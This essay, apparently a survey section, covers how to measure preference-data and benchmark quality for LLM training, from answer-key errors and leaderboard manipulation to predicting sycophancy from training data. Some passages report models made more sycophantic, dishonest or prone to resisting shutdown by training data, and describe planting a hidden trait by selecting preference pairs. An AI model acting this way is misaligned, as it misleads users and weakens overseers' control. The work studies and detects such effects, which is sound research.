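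Many errors came from rules that labelled responses automatically. RM-Bench's hard chat pairs compare a deliberately brief correct response with a detailed one that contains an injected error, and the brief one can be so thin that the detailed one is better despite its error. Part of a reward model's apparent preference for long answers may therefore be a fault in the test, which is one of those Wang and colleagues used to compare their HelpSteer3 reward models. Other errors came from older datasets whose labels nobody rechecked. In one pair, the response labelled as better says that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

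The HH-RLHF figure depends heavily on who confirms the errors. A single AI arbitrator confirmed 191 errors, at least two of three agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. On those 191 pairs, the models under test disagreed with the human label 73 to 83% of the time, so they were usually marked wrong for choosing the better answer. The true number of errors is probably much higher, because the arbitrators reviewed only the 450 most suspicious pairs.

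For SWE-bench Verified, at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model did not reliably solve. The most common fault was a test that requires details missing from the task description. For example, one hidden test requires a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution fails if it uses any other name. If none of the faulty tasks could be solved honestly, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%.

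OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after finding about 30% of its tasks broken. The best models had scored 80.3% on it, so they must have passed many broken tasks. Overly lenient tests explain only part of that score, because reviewers named them as the main fault in only 4 to 9% of the benchmark. Models may also have guessed the hidden requirements or seen the solutions in training.

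Flawed questions and annotation errors affect model rankings to varying degrees. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that removing badly written questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks shifted the rankings of ten models by up to two places, more than removing the same number of questions at random. Annotation errors have also distorted rankings on tests of database queries, according to *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026).

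A faulty answer key can also penalise honesty. Some questions in MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, have no valid answer, but the original key gave a number for them, so a model lost a point for declining to answer and gained one for inventing the expected number. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) proposes changing the key for these questions to "not available".

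### Who votes on a leaderboard

Leaderboards based on votes have no answer key, so their quality depends on who votes, what influences them and which models take part. Arena (formerly LMArena) publishes more about its prompts than its voters. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers votes from April to July 2025. Slightly more than half of the conversations were in English and 26% involved coding, a mix that suits programmers better than the general public. The data include no voter demographics, so nobody can reweight the votes to match a population.

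For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the UK and US through Prolific to compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

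Votes also provide little information about safety. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of answers were ties, compared with 10% when they asked for the overall winner. People chose their own topics, and ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to do anything dangerous. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) similarly concludes that preference votes favour perceived helpfulness and only weakly constrain correctness, honesty and safety.

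### Style and the rankings

Rankings on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, depend on style, as Arena's do. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 Compar:IA votes on 116 models. With other features held equal, a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same advantage in variety of vocabulary with 17% higher odds. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 models by at least ten places. The live site adjusts only for length and formatting, and that adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

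Such a large change could mean that the raw ranking is badly biased or that the adjustment removes real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with tests that don't use votes. For the 38 models that also appear in a broad index of capabilities, the ranking's correlation with the index was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven outside tests, though each difference could be due to chance. The lower correlations may be because better models structure their answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which is sensible until someone settles the question by showing voters controlled rewrites like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues.

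### Selective submission

Developers can improve their leaderboard position by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports finding 27 private Meta models on Arena before the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also submits models to Arena. The researchers entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

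Arena correctly replied that the two scores' margins of error overlap, but that same uncertainty is why picking the highest of several scores inflates the result. With a margin of about ±21 points, the best of ten identical copies would score about 16 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues' simulations give larger gains, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says the bias fades as new votes arrive.

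Much of the dispute is about two different gains from picking the version of a model that wins the most votes. If the versions are equally good at winning votes, the winner's lead is luck and will disappear with fresh votes. If one really is better, its lead will last, and the harm depends on whether winning votes is the right goal and whether the public gets the same model. In April 2025 the public got a different model from Meta's Llama 4 entry, and Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which Arena said Meta should have made clear that the entry was customised for human preference.

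Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several versions privately. Arena marks a pre-release score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, and a developer who wants early publication must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena also lists the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models were retired without notice. The policy addresses lucky scores and switched models, but outsiders still can't see how many versions a developer tried.

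### Leakage as a failure of timeliness

A test question stops being useful for evaluating a model once its answer leaks into the model's training data, even though the question and its label remain correct. As with preference pairs, how long a question stays useful depends on the model. A question from 2024 is still usable for a model whose training data end in 2023 but out of date for one whose data end in 2025.

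OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for leakage by having GPT-5 question them about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash gave word-for-word details of the description and the fix. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning recalled a parameter from the software's release notes.

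Leakage does not always change the order of the models. In *BenchMarker*, removing contaminated questions did not change the rank of any of the ten models. If every developer trains on the same public web pages, leakage may raise all the scores by similar amounts, which would make the ranking more trustworthy than the scores.

Wrong labels can help detect leakage, because a model that has never seen a benchmark's labels is less likely to reproduce their errors. In Land and Bikel's preference benchmarks, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels flagged as wrong, compared with about 38% for other reward models. It may have trained on the test pairs, or its developers may have tuned it to these benchmarks, but Land and Bikel could not tell which without access to its training data.

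Training on data that only resemble a test can also raise a model's score on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that Arena Hard uses a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Access to the conversations still matters, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of them.

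Collecting new items is the most reliable remedy. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, took 16,038 test pairs from Arena's votes partly because they could repeat the collection at any time. However, scores from before and after a replacement are not directly comparable unless some models are tested on both versions.

### Saturation

Test items can stop being useful even if no model has seen them. A question that every model gets right can't show which model is better, and a test with mostly such questions is saturated. In Land and Bikel's data, every generative model gave the same answer to 8% of the questions. A large share of these were clear safety cases, and about a third of RM-Bench's easy safety pairs dropped out of the analysis. It is good that models agree on these cases, but the pairs can no longer show which model is safer.

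Benchmarks can saturate quickly. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. As scores rise, errors in the answer key matter more, because models make fewer real mistakes while the number of wrong labels stays the same. A developer who keeps working on the remaining failures near the top of the scale may be training the model to reproduce the answer key's errors.

### Construct validity

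A test can have an error-free answer key, questions the model has not seen, and a wide spread of scores, and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the quality the test is named after, such as reasoning or harmlessness. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report scores as if they were the ability itself.

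Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares its results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |

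The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes benchmarks whose makers only argued that their design captures users' intentions better. Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, and Bean and colleagues single out alignment benchmarks, which often measure things like harmlessness that people define differently. For example, a benchmark that counts refusals rewards a model for refusing to explain how to store bleach safely. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52).

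### Measures that matter more for evaluation

**Answer-key error.** Experts should recheck a random sample of items, because an audit of suspicious or difficult ones doesn't give the overall rate. If the errors are random, the score formula can be turned round to estimate a model's true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{s-e}{1-2e}.$$

If a model scores 94.1% and 5% of the labels are wrong, its true accuracy is 99%. But if the experts find ten errors in 200 items, the error rate could be from about 2 to 8%. The model's true accuracy would be 95.9% at an error rate of 2%, and would reach 100% at 5.9%. Small samples are enough to show that an answer key is bad, but not to correct a score near 100%.

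To check whether a ranking of models is stable, a developer can draw a new set of items from the test at random, with repeats allowed, rank the models again, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the leading model stays first in only 600 of the draws, its lead is weak. Each draw should keep all the models' answers to an item together, because the models lose points to the same wrong labels.

A stricter check tests whether removing the few most influential votes changes the ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of Arena's votes, or one or two in 50,000, could change the top model. They chose the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, so the result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses experts and carefully written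 prompts, were more stable.

Neither check finds a bias that runs through the whole dataset. In a related test, *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) randomly flipped safety labels 1,000 times at realistic error rates. The rankings hardly changed, with average correlations of 0.93 to 0.98, but the paper warns that this doesn't rule out systematic errors.

**Separation between models.** Frick and colleagues include a measure of how well a test tells models apart. A simple version is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap:

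$$\text{Separation} = \frac{\text{pairs of models with non-overlapping intervals}}{\text{all pairs of models}}.$$

Twenty models form 190 pairs, so if a test clearly separates the two models in 133 of those pairs, its separation is 0.70. The figure depends on which models are compared. A developer should calculate it for models of similar strength, since almost any test can separate a very weak model from a very strong one.

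**Freshness** is the share of test items written after a given model's training data end. If 100 of 500 items are newer, freshness is 0.2. If the old and new items are equally difficult, the difference between the model's scores on them gives a rough estimate of the effect of leakage. A model that scores 80% on the old items and 65% on the new ones was probably trained on some of the answers. Calculating freshness requires the date of each item and the end date of the model's training data, including post-training data, which developers seldom publish.

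## Which measures predict how the trained model behaves

A quality measure is most useful to developers if it forecasts how a model will behave before they pay to train it. Researchers can test this by calculating the measure for many datasets, training the same starting model on each one with the same method, and checking whether the measure rises and falls with the trained models' behaviour. Let $q_i$ be the measured quality of dataset $i$ and $b_i$ the behaviour of the model trained on it, such as how often it flatters users. The measure's predictive validity is then the correlation

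$$r = \frac{\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}.$$

It is close to 1 or −1 if the behaviour follows the measure closely, and close to 0 if the measure is no help.

Most experiments on data quality test whether a flaw does harm, which is easier than determining which dataset a developer should use. For example, researchers flip labels in one dataset and find that the trained policy gets worse. This shows that label noise does harm if everything else stays the same. But real datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and annotators, and those differences may matter more. So even though label errors do harm, error rates can be a poor guide to choosing between datasets.

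### How many datasets the test needs

There are 24 ways to rank four datasets, so a worthless measure has a 1 in 24 chance of putting them in the same order as the trained models' behaviour. If a researcher tries ten independent worthless measures, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − (23/24)¹⁰, or 35%. Researchers can therefore use a comparison of four datasets, like the one Shen and colleagues made, to find promising measures but not to confirm that they predict behaviour.

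The table shows the range of true correlations that would be compatible with an observed correlation of 0.8, at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Number of datasets | Compatible true correlations |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.70 to 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.29 to 0.96 |
| 15 | 0.49 to 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 113 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

These ranges assume independent datasets. Fifteen datasets that share prompts or response models provide less evidence than fifteen unrelated ones. Researchers should also train on some datasets more than once, because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models, and no measure of the data can predict that difference.

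Thirty training runs are expensive, so many researchers test only part of how data affects behaviour. In RLHF, they can take existing reward models and test which of their properties predict a good policy.

### An accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

The usual way to judge a reward model is by its accuracy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this is not enough. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses that the policy usually writes, RLHF will be slow even if every ranking is right. They measure the spread of the scores with the reward variance,

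$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to the prompt $x$.

Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often and almost never writes gibberish:

| Answer | Policy's probability | True reward | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
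| Middling | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Poor | 1/3 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Gibberish | Almost 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly. Model B puts the poor answer above the middling one, so its accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. But most of model A's reward range separates gibberish from everything else, which doesn't help train a policy that doesn't write gibberish. Model A's reward variance is only 0.007, compared with 0.33 for model B.

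In a simple training step, each answer's logit (the number that the policy converts into a probability) changes by the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. One step of size 1 raises the probability of the good answer from 33% to 34% with model A and to 43% with model B. The policy's average true reward rises from 0 to 0.02 with model A and to 0.13 with model B, so the less accurate model is about six times as effective at this stage.

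Razin and colleagues prove that the time RLHF needs to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power of −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The variance depends on the policy's outputs, so the same reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another.

The researchers tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, treating an existing reward model's scores as the truth. They trained five reward models on preference data in which the policy had written the responses for 0 to 100% of the prompts. They made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order.

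| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94.

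These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them artificial. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rank the five ordinary models in the same order, so we can't tell from them which of the two helped. The negative correlation for accuracy on the policy's own responses comes from the sixth, compressed model. The result for accuracy on other models' responses is more worrying in practice, because most benchmarks measure this accuracy and would have ranked the five ordinary models almost backwards.

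High variance alone is not enough either. In a second experiment, with public reward models, training against the model with the highest variance raised that model's scores the most but did not produce the highest true reward, because the model was inaccurate.

### When accuracy does predict the result

*RewardBench 2* is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well scores on the benchmark predict a reward model's performance in two uses.

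The first was best-of-N selection, where a model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses per prompt, on seven tests that included mathematics, programming and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Chance is an implausible explanation for a correlation this high across so many reward models, though many of them share base models or training data.

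The second use was RLHF, with 17 reward models and one starting policy. Here the benchmark was useful mainly for finding bad reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests before training, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark brought the policy to about the same level as DPO.

The origin of the reward model mattered more. If it came from a different base model than the policy, even a top benchmark score often brought no improvement. Results also fell sharply when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in RLHF. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the best reward model's training recipe on their own model instead of downloading that reward model. For the same reason, a dataset that produced an excellent reward model for one lab may be less useful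 to another.

Benchmark scores also depend on factors other than the data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two preference collections and found that, for every base model, combining the collections worked better than using either alone. In mathematics, however, the choice of base model mattered far more than the data.

An earlier study did have people judge the policies trained with different reward models. Frick and colleagues had each of nine reward models score 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and another of the 16 became the rejected one. The researchers then trained one policy per reward model with DPO and collected 12,190 votes on Arena. The trained policies scored between 1,172 and 1,216. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original model's 1,178, although these differences are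 within the margins of error.

Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted these scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing language models barely predicted them. The original RewardBench correlated negatively with the scores, though the researchers had chosen only strong reward models, so there was little variation to predict.

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of measures and topics, so the best one probably looks better than it is. They found that a reward model's accuracy on its weakest topics predicted the result slightly better than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. This finding deserves a larger test. They suggest the policy can exploit a weakness in any topic. If so, developers should combine accuracy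 scores by taking something close to the minimum rather than the average.

The three studies mostly agree once one considers how each method uses the reward model's scores. Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N selection and of Frick and colleagues' version of DPO because both use only the order of the scores. RLHF also uses the size of the gaps between scores, and it keeps applying the reward model to new responses as the policy changes. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs measures neither the gaps nor how well the model scores new responses. None of the three studies tested whether accuracy predicts sycophancy or the refusal of dangerous requests.

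### Predicting sycophancy from the models that wrote the responses

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full test on an alignment behaviour. The researchers asked each model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, told it in 11 different ways that its correct answer was wrong, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer.

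For OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, this rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Half of the preference data came from Geng and colleagues' method, which labels a larger model's response as chosen and a smaller model's as rejected. The larger model was Qwen3-32B, which gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B.

Blank and colleagues suspected that DPO passes on this difference between the models that write the responses. They kept the prompts, generated new responses with nine models from three families, and trained OLMo 3 on 15 different pairings. As the quality measure they used

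$$q = \ln\frac{s_C}{s_R},$$

where $s_C$ is how often the writer of the chosen responses gives in and $s_R$ is the same rate for the writer of the rejected ones. For the two Qwen models, $q$ is ln 22.5, or 3.1. If both writers gave in equally often, it would be zero. The measure explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in ($R^2$ = 0.76, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.87).

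Training on the original Qwen pairs produced a rate of 35%. Reversing the labels produced a rate of 0.6%, far below the model's starting rate. Six other training methods that compare chosen with rejected responses raised the rate at least as much as DPO did, while training the model to imitate only the chosen responses had less than half the effect. The model therefore seems to learn mostly from the contrast between the two writers, as the students did in the experiment with the animal-loving judge.

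The 15 datasets share prompts, and only nine models wrote the responses, so the datasets are not independent. Larger models also tend to be more capable and more sycophantic, so differences in capability may explain some of $q$'s predictive power. Pairing models of equal capability but different sycophancy would separate the effects of the two traits.

Even so, this measure has better evidence behind it than most. Developers can calculate it without reading any pairs, but they need to know which model wrote each response. Blank and colleagues could not calculate $q$ for the preference data of another open model, Tülu 3, because the dataset does not include this information. When they replaced the responses in that dataset with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate of giving in more than doubled after DPO, whereas it had fallen slightly with the original responses.

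### Reading a dataset through a model's internal activity

If the writers are unknown, researchers can look for the same kind of contrast inside a model. As a language model reads a text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. To find a direction that stands for a trait such as sycophancy, one averages the activations for responses that show the trait and subtracts the average for neutral responses. For traits of character, the result is known as a persona vector. One can then project the training data onto this direction:

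$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(y_w^{(i)})-h(y_l^{(i)})\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $v$ is the persona vector and $h$ gives the activations for a response. Suppose there are only two activations, averaging (4, 5) for sycophantic responses and (1, 1) for neutral ones. The vector is then (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling it to length 1. If the chosen responses average (2, 3) and the rejected ones (2, 2), the shift is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A positive shift suggests that training will make the model more sycophantic.

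A persona vector requires someone to name the trait first. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using a sparse autoencoder, as Movva and colleagues did to find what annotators prefer, but on a model's activations. They grouped the features into clusters and measured how much more often each appeared in chosen than in rejected responses in Dolci, OLMo 3's preference dataset. They then trained a Llama model on Dolci with DPO and checked which features had become more common in its responses.

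The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.9. For particular kinds of prompt, the $R^2$ was only 0.58, partly because many of these kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data. The method also found that some pairs reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the model did refuse fewer harmful requests after DPO. It also correctly predicted that the model would use flattery when answering speculative physics questions and would provide links to sensitive resources. Nearly all of these links were invented.

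These $R^2$ values compare features within one dataset. They show that a developer can use the method to find out what a model is likely to learn from Dolci, but not whether the method could rank 15 datasets by how safe the resulting models would be. The prompts used to check the model also came from Dolci, and the model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts may be harder to predict.

A forecast of "sycophancy" is too vague to check unless it specifies the test. Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO on Dolci barely changed how sycophantic their Llama model was, though it already scored high on several standard tests. Blank and colleagues found that DPO more than doubled how often models gave in to objections, in both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which is also built on Llama. Both results can be right, because a model that flatters users from the start can still become more willing to abandon correct answers.

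In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how much training would change a model's behaviour. They averaged a model's activations over the training data, added that average to the untrained model's activations while it answered test questions, and used the resulting answers to predict how the trained model would answer. The training data were example answers, not preference pairs, and people and language models had screened out anything related to the target. The table shows how often the model named each target as its favourite.

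| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Searching for keywords and having GPT-4o read the data predicted none of these changes. The activation method got two about right, badly underestimated the third and got the direction of the fourth wrong. Its forecasts may also be less accurate in real use, because the researchers tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the best result.

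A second test used four datasets that made the model slightly less safe. The method correctly forecast an increase in unsafe answers for all four, from 40.75% to between 44.9% and 52.1%. But the two datasets it rated most harmful turned out to be the least harmful, and the rank correlation between forecast and result was −0.6. Four datasets are too few to conclude that the method ranks datasets backwards, but a developer using it to choose among these four would have chosen badly.

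### Whether people can foresee side effects

Developers often read a sample of the data to predict what a model would learn from it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. In the study, 21 machine learning researchers read datasets and chose which of eight behaviours each one would cause, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. The study used 64 datasets, each with about 150 ordinary-looking prompts and answers.

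| | Random guess | Researchers | Frontier language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named any behaviour that the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Named the behaviour that the dataset was designed to cause | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

A random guess is right half the time in the first row because many datasets caused several behaviours. Resisting shutdown appeared after training on 67% of the datasets, so always giving that answer would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did. Much of the language model's 86% also comes from this answer, which it usually gave when it missed the intended behaviour. The second row is a better measure of skill, and the model still did much better than the researchers on it.

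These datasets are a hard test because Ye and colleagues had searched for data with unexpected effects. They also contain single answers, and preference pairs may be easier or harder to judge. Still, the researchers could read every example and spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each prediction, more attention than most preference datasets get per 150 records.

Commercial developers have the same problem. Ye and colleagues, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, report that a dataset for teaching business skills to the previous model, Claude Opus 4.7, made it more dishonest, and that the problem emerged only after release. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 without the component responsible, which covered business skills and robustness against hostile agents. The new model was more honest, but *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary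 on Anthropic's document, notes that the model became somewhat worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and says the missing training is the likely reason.

The component may not have consisted of preference pairs, but it shows why one overall quality score is not enough. The same data probably made the model both more robust and less honest. A developer needs a separate forecast for each behaviour, including those unrelated to the data's purpose.

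### The limits of scoring records one by one

Most quality checks score each record and remove the bad ones. Dolci, the dataset Blank and colleagues used, would pass such a check. Only 4% of its conversations have more than one turn, only 11 of its roughly 260,000 pairs involve a user correcting a fact, and none of those shows the model wrongly giving in. The researchers used a method that had worked for other behaviours to find the pairs most responsible for sycophancy, but removing up to 60,000 of them had little effect.

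Suppose every pair pushes the model towards sycophancy by 0.02, and a score that estimates this push has a random error of about 1. A single pair gets a positive score only 51% of the time. But the average score of 25,000 pairs has an error of only 1/√25,000, or about 0.006, so the push is clear in the dataset as a whole. Removing the highest-scoring fifth of the pairs would remove only a fifth of the push, because their high scores are mostly due to chance.

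Logit-linear selection exploits the same effect deliberately. It scores each pair by how much a system prompt $s$, such as an instruction to be extremely sycophantic, raises a model's preference for the chosen response:

$$w = \log\frac{p(y_w\mid x,s)}{p(y_l\mid x,s)} - \log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p(y_l\mid x)}.$$

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) used it to select 25,000 of 740,000 existing preference pairs. Pairs selected this way look unrelated to the trait, yet training on them with DPO made models more sycophantic, including models from different families than the scoring model. Someone could therefore plant a trait in a dataset without writing or relabelling any pairs.

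Hu and colleagues also found a way to detect such selection. They searched for the system prompt that best explains the dataset's labels as a whole, then had a language model read it and guess how training on the dataset would change a model's behaviour. For most of the five models they tried, at least one of three searches produced a prompt that revealed the hidden trait, while searches on randomly chosen pairs almost never did. The method has so far been tested mainly on data that researchers had manipulated, and a single prompt may capture only the strongest effect in a dataset.

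Record scores are still useful when the cause is concentrated. Movva and colleagues greatly improved a reward model's accuracy on safety questions by reversing 1,000 votes against refusals. Bhalla and colleagues reduced excessive formatting by excluding the relevant words and symbols from training, but this worked less well for broad traits such as overconfidence. For refusals, it worked better to leave the data unchanged and penalize the unwanted feature in the reward. This made four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters refuse more harmful requests while keeping much of the skill they had gained from DPO.

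A developer can test whether filtering helps with two extra training runs, one without the worst-scoring pairs and one without the same number of random pairs. If the first model behaves much better, the cause of the bad behavior is concentrated in the worst-scoring pairs, and filtering works. If the two models behave alike, more filtering is unlikely to help, and changing the source of the responses makes more sense.

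## Running the measurements on a real collection

Developers have to plan gold pairs, repeats and overlapping labels before annotators start work, because they can't add them to a finished dataset. In this section's example, a developer wants 50,000 preference pairs for a general assistant, 2,500 of them about dangerous requests. A hundred annotators will judge 500 pairs each over ten weeks. At $2 a judgement, the labels will cost $100,000. The collection and its results are imaginary, but the methods are used in real collections or have been proposed for them.

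### The pilot and the gold pairs

In the pilot, five annotators judge the same 300 pairs. Suppose they mostly disagree on pairs where one answer is correct but rude and the other is polite but wrong. The guidelines don't rank correctness above tone, so the developer adds a rule. The missing rule was what Wand and Wang call a design failure, so more careful annotators would not have fixed it.

The developer also prepares gold pairs. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, say that a gold pair must have a clear answer and look like all the other pairs. They suggest using a reward model to select the pairs with the most certain predictions, then having experts check them. On most of the six datasets they tried, a reward model's predictions matched over 90% of the human labels in the most certain tenth of pairs.

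They also ran a test with 90 annotators. Some saw disguised gold pairs, and others saw obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". The disguised pairs separated accurate from inaccurate annotators better, because an inattentive person can still follow a plain instruction.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a person supplies. For 500 labels, that is about 22 questions. The paper also reports that workers notice and flag repeated gold questions. The developer draws the 22 questions from a pool of 200.

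Suppose the pass mark is 19 out of 22. A careful annotator who gets 95% of gold pairs right passes 98% of the time, and someone who guesses on every pair almost never does. But someone who guesses on a third of pairs gets about 80% of the gold pairs right and still passes a third of the time. Twenty-two questions are enough to catch people who don't read the responses, but too few to reliably catch people who read only some of them.

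### Repeats and overlaps

Checking each annotator against an expert seems the obvious alternative. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show why it works badly for preferences. Let $\eta$ be the share of pairs that an annotator judges carefully, with random clicks on the rest. Then

$$P(\text{agrees with expert}) = \frac{1+\bar c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad P(\text{repeats own answer}) = \frac{1+(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}.$$

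Here $\bar c$ is how strongly careful annotators and the expert tend to favour the same response, and $\delta$ is how often a careful annotator's second answer is no better than a coin toss. If many pairs are close calls, $\bar c$ might be 0.3. An annotator who is always careful then agrees with the expert 65% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs agrees 62% of the time. With $\delta$ at 0.1, their repeat rates are 95% and 86%, which are much easier to tell apart.

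Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that, on three of four real datasets, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator to make such distinctions reliably. With 100 annotators, even the low end would require 10,000 expert checks, which at $10 each would cost as much as all the labels.

This model assumes that careless people click at random. Someone who always picks the longer response is careless but perfectly consistent, so repeats don't reveal the problem. The developer therefore includes gold pairs in which the longer response is clearly worse.

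Each annotator sees 25 pairs twice, and two more people judge 2,500 of the pairs. Comparing the repeats with the overlaps separates real disagreement from noise. If two people agree on 74% of pairs and one person repeats the same choice on 90%, then by the earlier formula people's preferences really differ on 20% of pairs.

### The expert audit

The audit estimates how often the finished labels differ from an expert's judgement. To estimate a rate $p$ to within a margin $m$ at 95% confidence, the developer needs a random sample of

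$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

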